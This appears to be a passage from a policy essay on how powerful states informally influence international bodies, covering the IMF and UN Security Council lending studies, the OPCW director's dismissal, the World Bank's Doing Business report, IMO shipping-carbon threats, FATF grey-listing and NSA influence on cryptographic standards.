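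The secretary-general runs and represents the ITU but does not write its standards. Zhao could not get New IP adopted, and Bogdan-Martin cannot block a recommendation that the members support. The director of the standardization bureau is closer to the technical work, and governments re-elected Seizo Onoe, a Japanese engineer, to that post.

The 179 states at the conference also reached consensus on AI, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). They agreed that the ITU should promote secure and interoperable uses of AI and support international standards and best practices that make communications networks more efficient and resilient. It will also help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI. The conference also approved the ITU's strategic and financial plans for 2028 to 2031. None of the priorities it announced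 would give the ITU authority over who may train or run an AI model.

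## How powerful states influence international bodies outside the formal rules

China's backing was not enough to get New IP adopted at the ITU, but powerful states can also use informal influence, such as threats or the prospect of leaving. Political scientist Randall Stone's *Controlling Institutions* (2011) explains why states use these methods only sometimes and why weaker members put up with them.

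### An unwritten bargain

Stone uses the term "outside options" for a state's attractive alternatives to working through a body. He argues that a state with such options cannot credibly promise to obey a rule that would badly hurt it, because everyone knows it could leave. A weaker state can make that promise because it would lose more by leaving. The members therefore agree to give weaker states a larger share of formal control in ordinary periods than their size would earn them. In return, a leading state can take control for a while when it has an intense interest at stake.

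Stone's later essay, *Informal governance in international organizations* (2013), divides power into structural, formal and informal. Structural power is having outside options that would harm other states if used, and it works best when the state never has to use them. Formal power consists of votes, vetoes and committee seats. Informal power is the ability to get results outside the normal channels, for instance by lobbying the head of the staff before a proposal reaches the members. Powerful states have better information and quicker access to officials, and governments whose own interests are not involved usually defer to them.

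If a leading state overrides the rules too often, weaker members stop seeing the body as legitimate and may leave. Interference therefore has to carry some penalty, usually bad publicity. But if the penalty is too heavy, the leading state may lose interest in the body.

Stone's theory predicts that routine decisions will follow the written rules and that influence will appear in the exceptions. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, he expects exceptions for countries that matter to the United States and urgently need money. He also expects more informal influence where one state dominates a field and its interests change unpredictably.

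How easily a powerful state can informally influence an international body also depends on the kind of authority that members delegate. Judges are hard to influence because they must justify their decisions in legal terms. Officials with executive discretion are the easiest to influence. Member votes fall in between, because a powerful state can still shape the agenda beforehand. A body that granted or refused permission to run particular AI chips would be exercising executive discretion.

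The theory explains both why powerful states obey rules and why they break them, so it is easy to apply too loosely unless researchers measure the leading state's interests independently of the outcome. Stone also acknowledges that researchers disagree about the causes. In the journal issue his essay introduces, Mareike Kleine argues that EU governments depart from their voting rules mainly to help members facing political trouble at home, and disputes that state power matters much there.

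### Loans for members of the Security Council

The largest body of statistical evidence concerns the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions and authorize war. Five states are permanent members and can veto resolutions. The General Assembly elects the other ten members to two-year terms, and they cannot serve two terms in a row. A resolution needs nine votes. One elected member's vote rarely decides the result, but governments value broad support because it makes a war or an embargo easier to defend at home.

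*Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) tests whether elected members of the UN Security Council receive more help from the IMF, where the United States has the most votes. It uses data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004, or 7,146 country-years. Countries were under an IMF programme in 34% of the years they spent on the Council and in 28% of other years. Allowing for lasting differences between countries narrowed the gap to 4.2 percentage points, and a gap remained after economic and political controls were added. Elected members made up 6.5% of the observations, so the gap amounts to roughly twenty or thirty additional country-years of IMF programmes over half a century.

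Council membership did not make the loans larger, but some evidence suggested that it reduced the number of conditions attached to them. The pattern was similar at the World Bank, which finances development projects. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) studied 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that Council members received more projects but not larger loans.

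These studies looked at who sat on the Council but not at how members voted. For *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021) collected every vote on 2,530 proposed resolutions between 1946 and 2015. The table shows how much more money members received than comparable countries outside the Council.

| Source of money | Members that always voted with the United States | Members that voted against it at least once in the year |
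|---|---|---|
| US aid | 42% more | No significant difference |
| IMF loans | 51% more | No significant difference |
| World Bank loans | 51% more | No significant difference |

The 2021 study also examined whether the money came directly from the United States or through the IMF and World Bank. Its theory is that an American president can openly give aid to a friendly government, but uses the IMF or World Bank to reward an unfriendly one because doing so openly would draw criticism at home. American aid to Jordan, a friendly government, more than doubled in 2014 when it joined the Security Council, while its IMF and World Bank lending stayed flat. Bangladesh was voting against the United States more often in the General Assembly when it served on the Council in 1978 and 1979. Its American aid fell in 1979, but its IMF commitments rose from nothing to $85 million.

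One objection is that a country becoming more active in the world might both win a Council seat and attract more loans. Dreher and colleagues reply that regional turn-taking and term limits make the timing of membership close to arbitrary. They also found that IMF participation was no higher than usual in the years just before and after a country's term, which is hard to explain if the country had simply become more prominent or more needy.

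That reply is less convincing for the 2021 results, because governments choose how to vote. A government that wants better relations with Washington might vote with it and also adopt policies the IMF likes, without any exchange of favours. Dreher and colleagues control for how closely countries vote with the United States in the General Assembly, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out other hidden differences. For World Bank loans, the gap between loyal members and the rest was not statistically significant. The 51% figures should also be read with care, because most countries receive no new IMF loan in a typical year and the calculation combines the chance of getting a loan with its size.

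Copelovitch and Powers (2021), in *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics*, challenge the wider belief that the United States steers IMF lending to its friends. Most research measures friendship by votes in the General Assembly, but they found almost no correlation (−0.07) between that measure and the size of IMF loans relative to the borrower's economy. When they measured friendship by shared treaties and international organizations, countries further from the United States were more likely to get a loan in some of their tests. They call the evidence for American dominance mixed at best, and suggest that American interests often coincide with those of the other large shareholders. They did not retest the Security Council result, which is harder to attribute to other causes because it concerns changes within the same country over a short period.

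According to WID.world's *The Global Democratic Deficit* (2026), countries aligned with the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, receive about 70% of World Bank lending but have only 52% of the developing world's population. This association doesn't establish that the G7 influences lending, because its members may simply share the Bank's view of which governments spend loans well.

The Security Council studies are good evidence of influence over who receives loans, because the IMF is meant to lend according to economic need, and a temporary seat on the Council has nothing to do with that. But the effect is modest, and most lending follows economic criteria. The influence may also not extend to where World Bank projects go within a country. *International Politics and the Subnational Allocation of World Bank Development Projects* (2021) found little evidence that Council membership affected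 their location.

The evidence only partly fits Stone's theory. The 2008 study found no larger effect in years of major diplomatic events, whereas the 2021 study found that votes on important resolutions accounted for the link. If the later finding is right, members receive favours when their votes matter most, as Stone would predict. But the steady advantage found in the earlier study seems more consistent with large shareholders keeping every elected member in their debt in case they need its vote.

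### Removing the head of the chemical weapons body

A state can also try to replace the person in charge. In 1997, José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants and the destruction of weapons under a 1993 treaty. Its members reappointed him a year early, in 2000, for a second term due to run until 2005.

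In early 2002 the United States, which paid over a fifth of the budget of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), demanded the removal of its director-general, José Bustani. It accused him of mismanaging money and acting without consulting members. Bustani said the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have meant OPCW inspections there while Washington was building a case for war. An American motion of no confidence failed in the Executive Council in March. Washington then called a special conference of all the members, which voted in April to dismiss him by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the motion passed even though fewer than half of the governments taking part supported it.

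Bustani complained to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes for many international bodies. According to Migalhas, a Brazilian legal news site, he argued that "lack of confidence" was too vague a reason and that the conference had given in to political pressure. In 2003 the tribunal set the dismissal aside in *Judgment No. 2232*. The judges found that the conference had acted at American insistence, and held that the head of an international body needs protection from dismissal at will if the body is to be independent. They awarded him his pay for the rest of his term and €50,000 in damages.

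*Casenote*, a legal commentary on the case, points out that he was both an employee on a fixed-term contract and the organization's chief officer. The tribunal could protect him as an employee, but by the time it ruled, his successor had run the OPCW for a year. Compensation did not restore the independence that the dismissal had damaged, and every later director-general knew what had happened.

The vote followed a formal procedure, so the case for capture rests on the pressure behind it. The link between American pressure and the dismissal is strong, since the United States started the process and pursued it after losing the first vote. It is less certain that the dismissal went against the OPCW's purpose, because members had a good reason to replace Bustani if he had mismanaged the organization. The 43 abstentions suggest that many governments were not persuaded that he had but did not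 want to oppose the United States, which is the kind of deference Stone describes.

### Changing the data in "Doing Business"

At the World Bank, managers changed the results of the annual *Doing Business* report before governments had voted on anything. The report ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to start and run a company. Governments cared about the rankings because investors did, and some rewrote laws to improve their rank.

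The World Bank paused its Doing Business report in 2020 after staff reported irregularities, and its board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. WilmerHale reported in September 2021 that China had been about to fall from 78th to 85th place in the edition published in 2017. Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about the country's ranking, and the Bank needed China's support for a capital increase it was seeking from members. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked staff whether a different method, such as including Hong Kong's data, would raise China's ranking. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, and an adviser pressed for changes to particular data points. Staff changed three of China's indicators, and China stayed in 78th place. The next spring, members agreed to a capital increase of $13 billion.

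WilmerHale also found irregular changes in the 2020 edition that benefited Saudi Arabia, which replaced Jordan as the most improved economy. Some staff told investigators they had feared retaliation if they objected.

The Bank ended the report on the day it published the findings. Georgieva, who had moved to lead the IMF, rejected the conclusions about her. The IMF's board reviewed them and decided they did not conclusively show she had acted improperly, and she kept her job.

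WilmerHale did not show that a Chinese official asked for any particular number to be changed. Managers may have acted on what they thought China wanted. The case is therefore weaker evidence of deliberate action by a state, but more worrying as an example of how influence works, because a government can benefit without making a demand that anyone could report. The alteration itself is unusually well documented, since the investigators could compare the figures before and after. Public data and a published method would make such a change easier to spot. The Bank's replacement report, *Business Ready*, has no overall ranking, which removes the number that governments most wanted to change.

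### Threats over the shipping carbon price

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, spent years negotiating a charge on greenhouse gas emissions from large ships. In April 2025 its environment committee approved a plan by 63 votes to 16. Ships that missed targets for cleaner fuel would pay up to $380 for each tonne of emissions over the limit. Adopting the plan required a two-thirds majority at a meeting that October.

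The United States, which had left the April talks, threatened governments that supported the plan. A week before the vote, the secretaries of state, energy and transportation announced that they were considering port bans and extra port fees for those countries' ships, visa restrictions for their crews, and sanctions on officials who sponsored climate policies. President Trump called the plan a "scam" tax and said the United States would not obey it. Several delegates complained of intimidation. Saudi Arabia then moved to postpone the decision for a year, and the motion passed 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions. Greece and Cyprus, which have large shipping industries, abstained even though the EU had agreed to support the plan.

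Opponents could block the plan by postponing it, which needed only a simple majority and spared governments from voting against a climate measure that many had recently approved. Amendments to the shipping treaty take at least 16 months to come into force after adoption, so the one-year delay also made the original March 2027 start impossible, whatever members decided in 2026.

The threats probably changed some votes, but it is hard to say how many. The two meetings voted on different questions, so comparing 63 supporters in April with 49 opponents of delay in October proves little. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters had opposed the plan from the start, and some shipowners were lobbying against it. Still, the timing, the explicit threats and the number of governments that abstained make this stronger evidence of outside pressure changing votes than most cases provide. The IMO has resisted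 pressure before. In 2016, for example, it kept to an early date for cleaner ship fuel, but its members did not then face such threats from the United States.

The benchmark is also clearer than usual, because the IMO's members had agreed in 2023 to aim for net-zero emissions by or around 2050. A government could sincerely argue that this plan was a bad way to reach that goal, but threatening another country's officials with personal sanctions is not an argument of that kind.

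### Leaving and withholding money

The threat of leaving is central to Stone's theory, and the United States has recently carried it out many times. On his first day in office in January 2025, Trump ordered withdrawal from the WHO, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 his government announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, at the end of 2026. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 international organizations and agreements, including the UN climate convention and the panel of scientists that assesses climate research.

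The WHO had relied on the United States for about a sixth of its money. It cut its planned budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21%, to $4.2 billion, and other members agreed to raise their compulsory contributions by 20%. The cuts affected health programmes unrelated to Washington's complaints. A state that leaves also loses its vote and easy access to the staff, and it cannot threaten to leave again until it returns. It can keep influence elsewhere, however. Codex accepts members of either the WHO or the FAO, so a government that leaves only one of them can keep its seat.

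Withholding money does not always change a body's decision. When UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, US law required the United States to stop paying its dues, about 22% of the budget. UNESCO cut programmes and staff but did not reverse its decision, and the United States lost its vote in 2013. A body can bear such a loss if its members value the decision enough, though this would be harder for one with few other funders or a small reserve.

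The United States has made threats more openly and left more bodies, whereas Stone expected that a less dominant United States would have to act with more restraint to preserve the legitimacy of the bodies it uses. Either its structural power has not declined as much as he expected, or its present government values legitimacy less. His model is consistent with both explanations, which is a reason to be careful about using it to forecast a particular government's behaviour.

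### Capture and the open use of a vote

Stone (2011), in *Conclusions*, describes voting under formal rules and informal influence based on power as two separate ways of reaching decisions that operate side by side in the same body. A state that votes against a carbon price and explains why is using the formal rules. Its vote may be selfish or mistaken, but other members can see it, answer the state's arguments and outvote it. The state's conduct would be capture only if it repeatedly worked outside those rules and against the body's purpose.

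None of the three cases fully meets that definition alone. The OPCW dismissal was a single event. Repeated changes to *Doing Business* favoured governments and undermined the report's purpose, but investigators traced them to managers rather than to direct orders from a state. The shipping threats were clearly informal and conflicted with an agreed goal, though the decision was only to postpone. The lending studies describe a repeated pattern but cannot show that any one loan was payment for a vote. It is similarly uncertain whether the FATF lists weak countries more readily than strong ones.

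States can do more damage by openly using the formal rules than by applying pressure in secret. WTO members appoint judges to the Appellate Body by consensus, so one government can block every appointment. The United States did this openly from 2017, complaining that the judges had exceeded their powers. By December 2019 too few judges remained to hear appeals, so a government that lost a case could prevent a final ruling by appealing. If compute authorization required a signature from every key holder, a state that controlled one key holder could likewise stop the chips without breaking a rule.

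## Uneven listing of strong and weak states by the Financial Action Task Force

The FATF, the anti-money-laundering body, decides by consensus, but most of the countries it evaluates have no seat of their own. It publishes a grey list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring and a shorter black list of those it considers the most serious risks. Banks around the world consult both lists, and critics argue that the FATF's members treat one another more leniently than non-members.

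### From evaluation to listing

The FATF has 38 member jurisdictions, including Russia, whose membership is suspended (FATF, 2026). The European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council bring the total to 40 members. South Africa is the only member from sub-Saharan Africa. Most other countries belong to one of nine regional bodies, such as the Caribbean Financial Action Task Force. These bodies evaluate their own members and send delegations to the plenary, the full meeting, held three times a year, where the FATF makes its decisions. Representatives of more than 200 jurisdictions took part in the October 2026 meetings, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*, but only FATF members count towards consensus.

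The process starts with an evaluation. Officials from other governments study a country's laws, visit for about two weeks and draft a report with two sets of ratings, according to The Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026). The technical ratings cover 40 recommendations and show whether a country has the required laws and powers. Each is compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. The effectiveness ratings cover 11 outcomes, such as whether courts convict money launderers, and can be high, substantial, moderate or low.

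Effectiveness ratings depend more on the evaluators' judgement. The FATF's secretariat and plenary can also change the team's ratings before adopting the report. *Biases in National AML Risk Assessments* (Littrell, 2021), a paper from the Central Bank of The Bahamas, reports that countries outside the FATF typically learn of these changes only after the decision.

Poor enough ratings send a country to the FATF's review group. In the fourth round of evaluations, which began in 2014 and produced most of the present list, any one of these results was enough:

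- a rating of partially compliant or non-compliant on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations
- such a rating on at least three of six core recommendations, which cover the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, freezing terrorists' assets, checking customers, keeping records and reporting suspicious transactions
- a moderate or low rating on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, with at least two of them low
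- a low rating on at least six outcomes

The review group gave priority to countries with financial sectors of at least $5 billion. A member or a regional body could also nominate a country because of a particular risk, regardless of its ratings.

A country that crosses a threshold usually has a year to fix the worst problems. The review group then examines its progress and advises the plenary, which decides whether to list it. A listed country's government commits to an action plan with deadlines and reports on it regularly. Once the country finishes the plan, a team visits to confirm the reforms, and the plenary removes it from the list. A country that fails to carry out its plan can move to the black list, as Myanmar did in October 2022.

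### Scores of rich and poor countries

Littrell looked for bias in the ratings themselves. He gave each rating a number from 1 (best) to 4, squared it, averaged the results and ranked the 106 countries that had fourth-round evaluations by April 2021. Other scoring methods produced nearly the same ranking. The median white-majority country ranked 27th for effectiveness, and the median black-majority country ranked 87th. The gap was much smaller for technical compliance, where the median ranks were 43.5 and 71.

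The United States ranked 77th for technical compliance and 4th for effectiveness. Australia, Canada and New Zealand also ranked higher for effectiveness than for technical compliance. Small islands showed the reverse, such as Vanuatu, which ranked 9th for technical compliance and 102nd for effectiveness.

Rich countries might simply be better at catching launderers, so Littrell ran regressions on the 61 white-majority and black-majority countries. His equation for a country's effectiveness rank is:

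E = 49 − 1.62 ln(G) − 7.23 ln(Y) − 18W + 20S + 0.27T + 22B

G is the size of the economy in billions of dollars, Y is income per head in thousands of dollars, and T is the technical rank. W is 1 for the four former British colonies, S is 1 for small islands, and B is 1 for black-majority countries; each is 0 otherwise. A higher E means a worse rank. For a country with an economy of $20 billion, income of $2,000 per head and a technical rank of 70, the equation predicts a rank of 58th without a black majority and 80th with one. This 22-place difference is statistically significant. In the matching equation for technical compliance, the difference was eight places and could easily have been due to chance.

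The result does not isolate the effect of race. Littrell admits that readers could accuse him of "data torture" for fitting so many variables to 61 countries. The equation also omits FATF membership and the quality of courts, police and public administration, which income per head captures only roughly. In the sample, 20 of the 38 white-majority countries were FATF members, compared with none of the 23 black-majority countries. South Africa, a member, was missing because the FATF had not yet published its evaluation. The estimated effect of a black majority may therefore partly reflect the advantage of membership.

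Littrell also compared the FATF's ratings with an outside experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman. They had emailed banks around the world asking to open accounts, sometimes with obvious signs of risk, and recorded which banks asked for proper documents. Only one of the 14 black-majority countries in their data fell in the worst quarter, compared with 15 of 23 in the FATF's effectiveness ratings. However, the experiment tested only one task that banks perform and did not cover investigations or trials. The ranking also counted only improper replies, so banks that ignored the emails made their country look safer.

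The FATF treats convictions and fines as signs of an effective system, while Littrell thinks years of heavy fines show a country "awash in dirty money". Both could be true of the United States, and the ratings cannot settle the question because nobody has a reliable measure of how much dirty money passes through each country.

### Pakistan, Russia and Myanmar

In early 2018 the United States, with British, French and German support, nominated Pakistan for the FATF's grey list over the financing of militant groups. According to press reports, China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey objected, but China and Saudi Arabia later dropped their objections and Turkey could not block the decision alone. The FATF listed Pakistan that June, more than a year before Pakistan's regional body published its evaluation of the country.

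When the evaluation appeared in 2019, it rated Pakistan low on 10 of the 11 outcomes and less than largely compliant on 30 of the 40 recommendations. Those scores would have qualified Pakistan for review, but the sequence was unusual. Myanmar, which the same regional body evaluated in 2018 and also rated low on most outcomes, went through the ordinary observation period and joined the list in February 2020. Some African countries with similarly poor ratings never joined it because their financial sectors were too small to be a priority. Pakistan has a larger financial sector and has been home to groups on the UN's terrorism list, so greater risk could explain its treatment just as well as weaker diplomatic support.

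Pakistan's removal from the list was also slow. By June 2021 it had completed 26 of the 27 items in its plan, but the FATF kept it on the list and agreed a second plan with it. The remaining item concerned prosecuting leaders of terrorist groups, the main reason for listing Pakistan. A month later India's foreign minister told members of his party that India's efforts had kept Pakistan on the list. Members rarely claim such influence publicly, though his audience wanted to hear it. Pakistan left the list in October 2022.

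The FATF treated Russia very differently. It suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, a year after the invasion of Ukraine, saying that the country's actions ran counter to the FATF's core principles. Ukraine repeatedly asked the FATF to blacklist Russia, but members did not agree. Bloomberg reported in May 2023 that Russia had warned India and other countries that their energy and defence deals could suffer if they did not help prevent a listing.

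Those threats would be informal influence of the kind Stone describes. They may not have changed the result, because China, India and other members had their own reasons to oppose a listing. There was also a principled case against listing Russia. It had done fairly well in its 2019 evaluation, and a list meant for weak controls on money laundering would lose credibility if members used it to punish a war. Ukraine answered that Russia was now evading sanctions and dealing with Iran and North Korea, both on the black list, and that the 2019 evaluation could not reflect this. Still, members acted on a specific risk in Pakistan before an evaluation and did not do so with Russia, which had held a seat for most of the task force's history and had more powerful friends.

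A more recent attempt to change the list failed, at least at first. *Japan pushes to remove Myanmar from global financial watchdog's blacklist* (2026) cites two unnamed sources, one of them a senior Japanese official, who said Japan wanted Myanmar off the blacklist to make business there easier. That reason is unrelated to money laundering. The plenary kept Myanmar on the list that week and warned of stronger measures if the country did not make more progress.

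### Members on the list, and how to tell bias from capacity

FATF membership does not guarantee protection from the grey list, even for a G20 country. When Littrell wrote, no member was on the list, and he treated this as a sign of bias. But the FATF had listed Iceland, a rich member, in October 2019 and removed it a year later. Turkey joined the list in October 2021, two months after his paper, and stayed until June 2024. South Africa was on it from February 2023 to October 2025.

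| Date | Jurisdictions on the grey list | In sub-Saharan Africa | FATF members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2021 | 19 | 7 | 0 |
| February 2024 | 21 | 12 | 2 (South Africa, Turkey) |
| October 2026 | 18 | 4 | 0 |

Sub-Saharan Africa had 12 of the 21 places in early 2024, or 57%, although it has about a quarter of the world's countries. Low state capacity explains part of this. To earn a good effectiveness rating, a country needs trained investigators, working courts, searchable company records and banks that can afford to check their customers. Giles Thomson, the FATF's president, told reporters in October 2026 that evaluators had rated 84% of outcomes in the world's least developed countries as low. A poor country may also lack the staff to collect the statistics and case files that would persuade evaluators, so its rating could understate what it does.

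Low state capacity and bias would both produce a list full of poor countries, so counting the listed countries cannot distinguish between them. A better test would compare countries with the same ratings and similar financial sectors to see whether members, or close allies of large members, were less likely to be listed or left the list sooner. Because it compares countries with the same ratings, this test could detect bias in the plenary's decisions but not in the ratings themselves.

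Bias in the ratings would be easier to find in the changes the plenary makes. If the FATF published each team's draft ratings, researchers could check whether powerful countries won more upgrades than weak ones. They could also look for countries bunched just inside the thresholds for review. China's 2019 evaluation gave it poor technical ratings on 18 recommendations, two short of the number that would have sent it to review, and moderate or low ratings on eight outcomes, one short. One such case may well be a coincidence, but a cluster of powerful countries in the same position would be hard to explain by capacity.

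The FATF's timetable may also have favoured members. By April 2021, seven years into the round, it had not published evaluations of nine of its 37 member countries, including France, Germany, India and Japan, while 78 non-members had theirs. A country cannot cross a threshold until it has been evaluated, so the late members went years without exposure to listing. The timing is weak evidence of intent, since regional bodies carried out most evaluations of non-members and the pandemic delayed others.

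### What listing costs a country

Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. In the United States it does not by itself require banks to make extra checks on every customer linked to the country, according to The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). The EU usually adds grey-listed countries to its own high-risk list, which obliges European banks to make extra checks. A bank may decide that a small country's business is not worth the expense and stop dealing with that country's banks.

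Estimates of the cost of grey-listing vary widely. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold studied 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, using machine learning to choose which other influences to control for. They found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after grey-listing, which would be $3.8 billion for a country with a GDP of $50 billion.

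Other researchers found smaller effects, partly because they measured different things. In a 2016 study of data from SWIFT, the network that carries banks' payment messages, Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent as many as before. In 2017, Olga Balakina, Angelo D'Andrea and Donato Masciandaro found that listing had no consistent effect on cross-border bank flows. Naafey Sardar estimated in a 2021 paper for the Islamabad think tank Tabadlab that listing cost Pakistan $38 billion in GDP between 2008 and 2019.

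All these estimates are complicated by the fact that countries often enter the list during a political or economic crisis that would have driven money away anyway. Pakistan, for example, needed IMF loans in 2008 and 2019, and the harm from those crises is hard to separate from the harm of listing. The evidence suggests that listing does economic harm to many countries, but it is not enough to put a single figure on that harm.

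The threat of that cost is also why the list works. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime sooner than comparable unlisted countries. A body that authorized AI compute could put similar pressure on governments, and the consequences would be more certain because chips that lose their permission stop working.

### The revised criteria and the evaluation of the United States

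In October 2024 the FATF changed its criteria for choosing which countries to review after a poor evaluation. It now prioritizes its own members, high-income countries with more than two banks, and other countries with financial sectors above $10 billion, double the earlier threshold. The UN's least developed countries are exempt unless the FATF decides that one poses a significant risk, in which case that country can have two years to improve instead of one. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that the plenary also agreed in October 2026 to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries.

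These changes address the complaint that the FATF spent its effort on countries too small to matter to global finance. They do not lower the standards, so an exempt country may still receive poor ratings, which banks can read even if the country is not on a list.

Four countries joined the grey list in 2026, and none is among the least developed. The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) records the addition of Kuwait and Papua New Guinea in February, and the department's June notice records the addition of Iraq and Bosnia and Herzegovina. Algeria and Namibia left in June, and Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left in October. Africa's share of the list has fallen since 2024, but the new criteria explain little of the fall, because most of the African countries that left had completed action plans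 agreed under the old criteria.

The 18 jurisdictions that remained on the grey list after the October plenary were Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remained on the black list.

The FATF published its latest evaluation of the United States on 1 December 2026. According to ABC Color's *El GAFI alerta de deficiencias contra el blanqueo en Estados Unidos* (2026), the country received high or substantial ratings on nine of the 11 outcomes and was at least largely compliant on 30 of the 40 recommendations. Evaluators credited it with 6,441 money laundering convictions and more than $18 billion in recovered assets between 2021 and 2025.

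The main weakness was company ownership, on which the United States received a low rating, as it had in 2016. Congress passed a law in 2021 that required companies to report their real owners, but the Treasury later exempted American owners and companies formed in the United States. Lawyers, accountants and estate agents also still have no comprehensive duties to prevent money laundering.

The FATF placed the United States in enhanced follow-up and gave it three years to correct the main deficiencies. Canada, which had no low ratings and fell short on only four recommendations, went into regular follow-up. The difference is modest, and neither status puts a country on an FATF list. According to FATF's *Handout 5th Round Procedures*, both kinds of country report after three years, but the FATF analyses the report of a country in enhanced follow-up, while a country in regular follow-up reports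 on itself.

The United States was well clear of the fourth round's main thresholds, so it did not need special favour to stay off the grey list. But the thresholds count every outcome equally for every country. Because people all over the world use American companies and currency, hidden ownership in the United States matters far more to launderers than it does in a small economy, yet it counts as one low rating in both. The British Virgin Islands, which also sells companies to foreigners, is on the grey list because it did poorly on more of the other measures. A large country can therefore stay off the list while leaving open one of the gaps that matter most to launderers elsewhere, as long as it does well on enough of the other measures.

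## Security agencies and international cryptography standards

Critics can dispute the FATF's ratings because it publishes them, but a cryptographic standard can favour one state without any visible sign in the published text. If a designer hides a weakness in an encryption method, the method still encrypts messages and passes product tests, so its users notice nothing. Only specialists can look for the weakness, and many of them work for the intelligence agencies that would gain from it.

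An encryption standard should keep out everyone the user has not let in. This benchmark is much simpler than those for food or banking rules, where people disagree about what the public interest requires. Departures from the encryption benchmark are hard to detect, because the people they harm do not know they have been harmed.

The best-documented cases involve the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and also helps protect American ones. Its expertise makes it a valuable adviser on standards, but it also has a reason to want standards that only it can break.

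### The random-number standard

Encryption software makes secret keys from numbers that nobody else should be able to predict. In 2003 X9, an American industry committee that writes standards for financial services, added a number generator from the NSA, Dual EC, to a draft standard. Two other bodies adopted the generator before X9 finished its standard in 2007. Ashur and Luykx, in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, date its adoption by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to November 2005. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes standards for federal computer systems, followed in 2006.

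In 2005 X9's members, including NIST, learned that whoever designed the random number generator could have kept a secret way to defeat it. In 2006 researchers reported a separate flaw in its output. NIST kept the generator at the NSA's urging, partly because the Defense Department was already using it. The drafters added an optional safeguard but still recommended the NSA's original settings. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers publicly repeated the 2005 warning, with little effect on the standard.

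In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, described an NSA programme that aimed to weaken commercial encryption products and influence standards. Within days NIST advised against using the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG, eight years after the first warning about it, and in April 2014 NIST removed it from its draft guidance.

*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, 2014) reviewed what had gone wrong, with help from seven outside experts. NIST's staff told the reviewers that they had asked whether they thought the generator had a trapdoor, meaning a secret way in. They should have asked whether a generator that might have one belonged in a standard at all. The staff had concentrated on the other generators in the draft, which were closer to their expertise.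 They were in much the same position as the less expert regulators in Hakenes and Schnabel's model, who accept arguments they cannot check.

NIST staff's own accounts of giving way to the NSA are strong evidence of influence. The evidence that the NSA built a trapdoor is circumstantial. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist on the panel, thought it "highly likely", but the NSA does not confirm that the leaked documents are genuine. Felten also argued that NIST would have been wrong to keep the generator even if the NSA had been honest, because the possibility of a trapdoor discouraged people from using the standard. Less is publicly known about how ISO came to adopt the generator. According to a leaked memo reported by The New York Times, the NSA became the sole editor of the international text after a start that the agency called "a challenge in finesse".

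The NSA's advice has also made standards stronger. In the 1970s it changed the design of the Data Encryption Standard without explaining why, and outside researchers took until about 1990 to work out that the changes protected users. But the agency also pressed for a shorter key, which weakened the standard, and Felten knew of no technical justification for that. The NSA explained neither piece of advice, so an outsider in the 1970s could not have told which was helpful and which was harmful.

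### Crypto AG

The history of Crypto AG, though it was a company and not a standards body, shows how long a state can secretly control equipment that others trust. The firm sold encryption machines from Switzerland to governments that did not make their own. According to the National Security Archive (2020), a research institute in Washington, an informal understanding between the firm's founder, Boris Hagelin, and American intelligence grew out of a meeting in 1951. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) recounts that in 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly agreed to run the company together. The firm sold secure machines to some customers, and sold others machines whose messages the agencies could read.

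The fullest official account of the Crypto AG case is GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020), the report of the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. In 1977 Crypto AG's former head of research told the Swiss federal police that the American and German agencies owned the firm and ordered it to put flaws in machines for export. The army's signals office suggested testing a machine sold abroad, but could not obtain a suitable one until 1982. In 1983 its experts reported that they could neither prove nor rule out tampering.

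The allegations returned after Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months on suspicion of spying. The company dismissed him after his release, and the press took up his story. In 1994 the police questioned him and 20 other people connected with the firm, but only two of them could describe any tampering. The police traced the firm's ownership as far as a foundation in Liechtenstein and closed their inquiry in 1995 without learning who owned the company.

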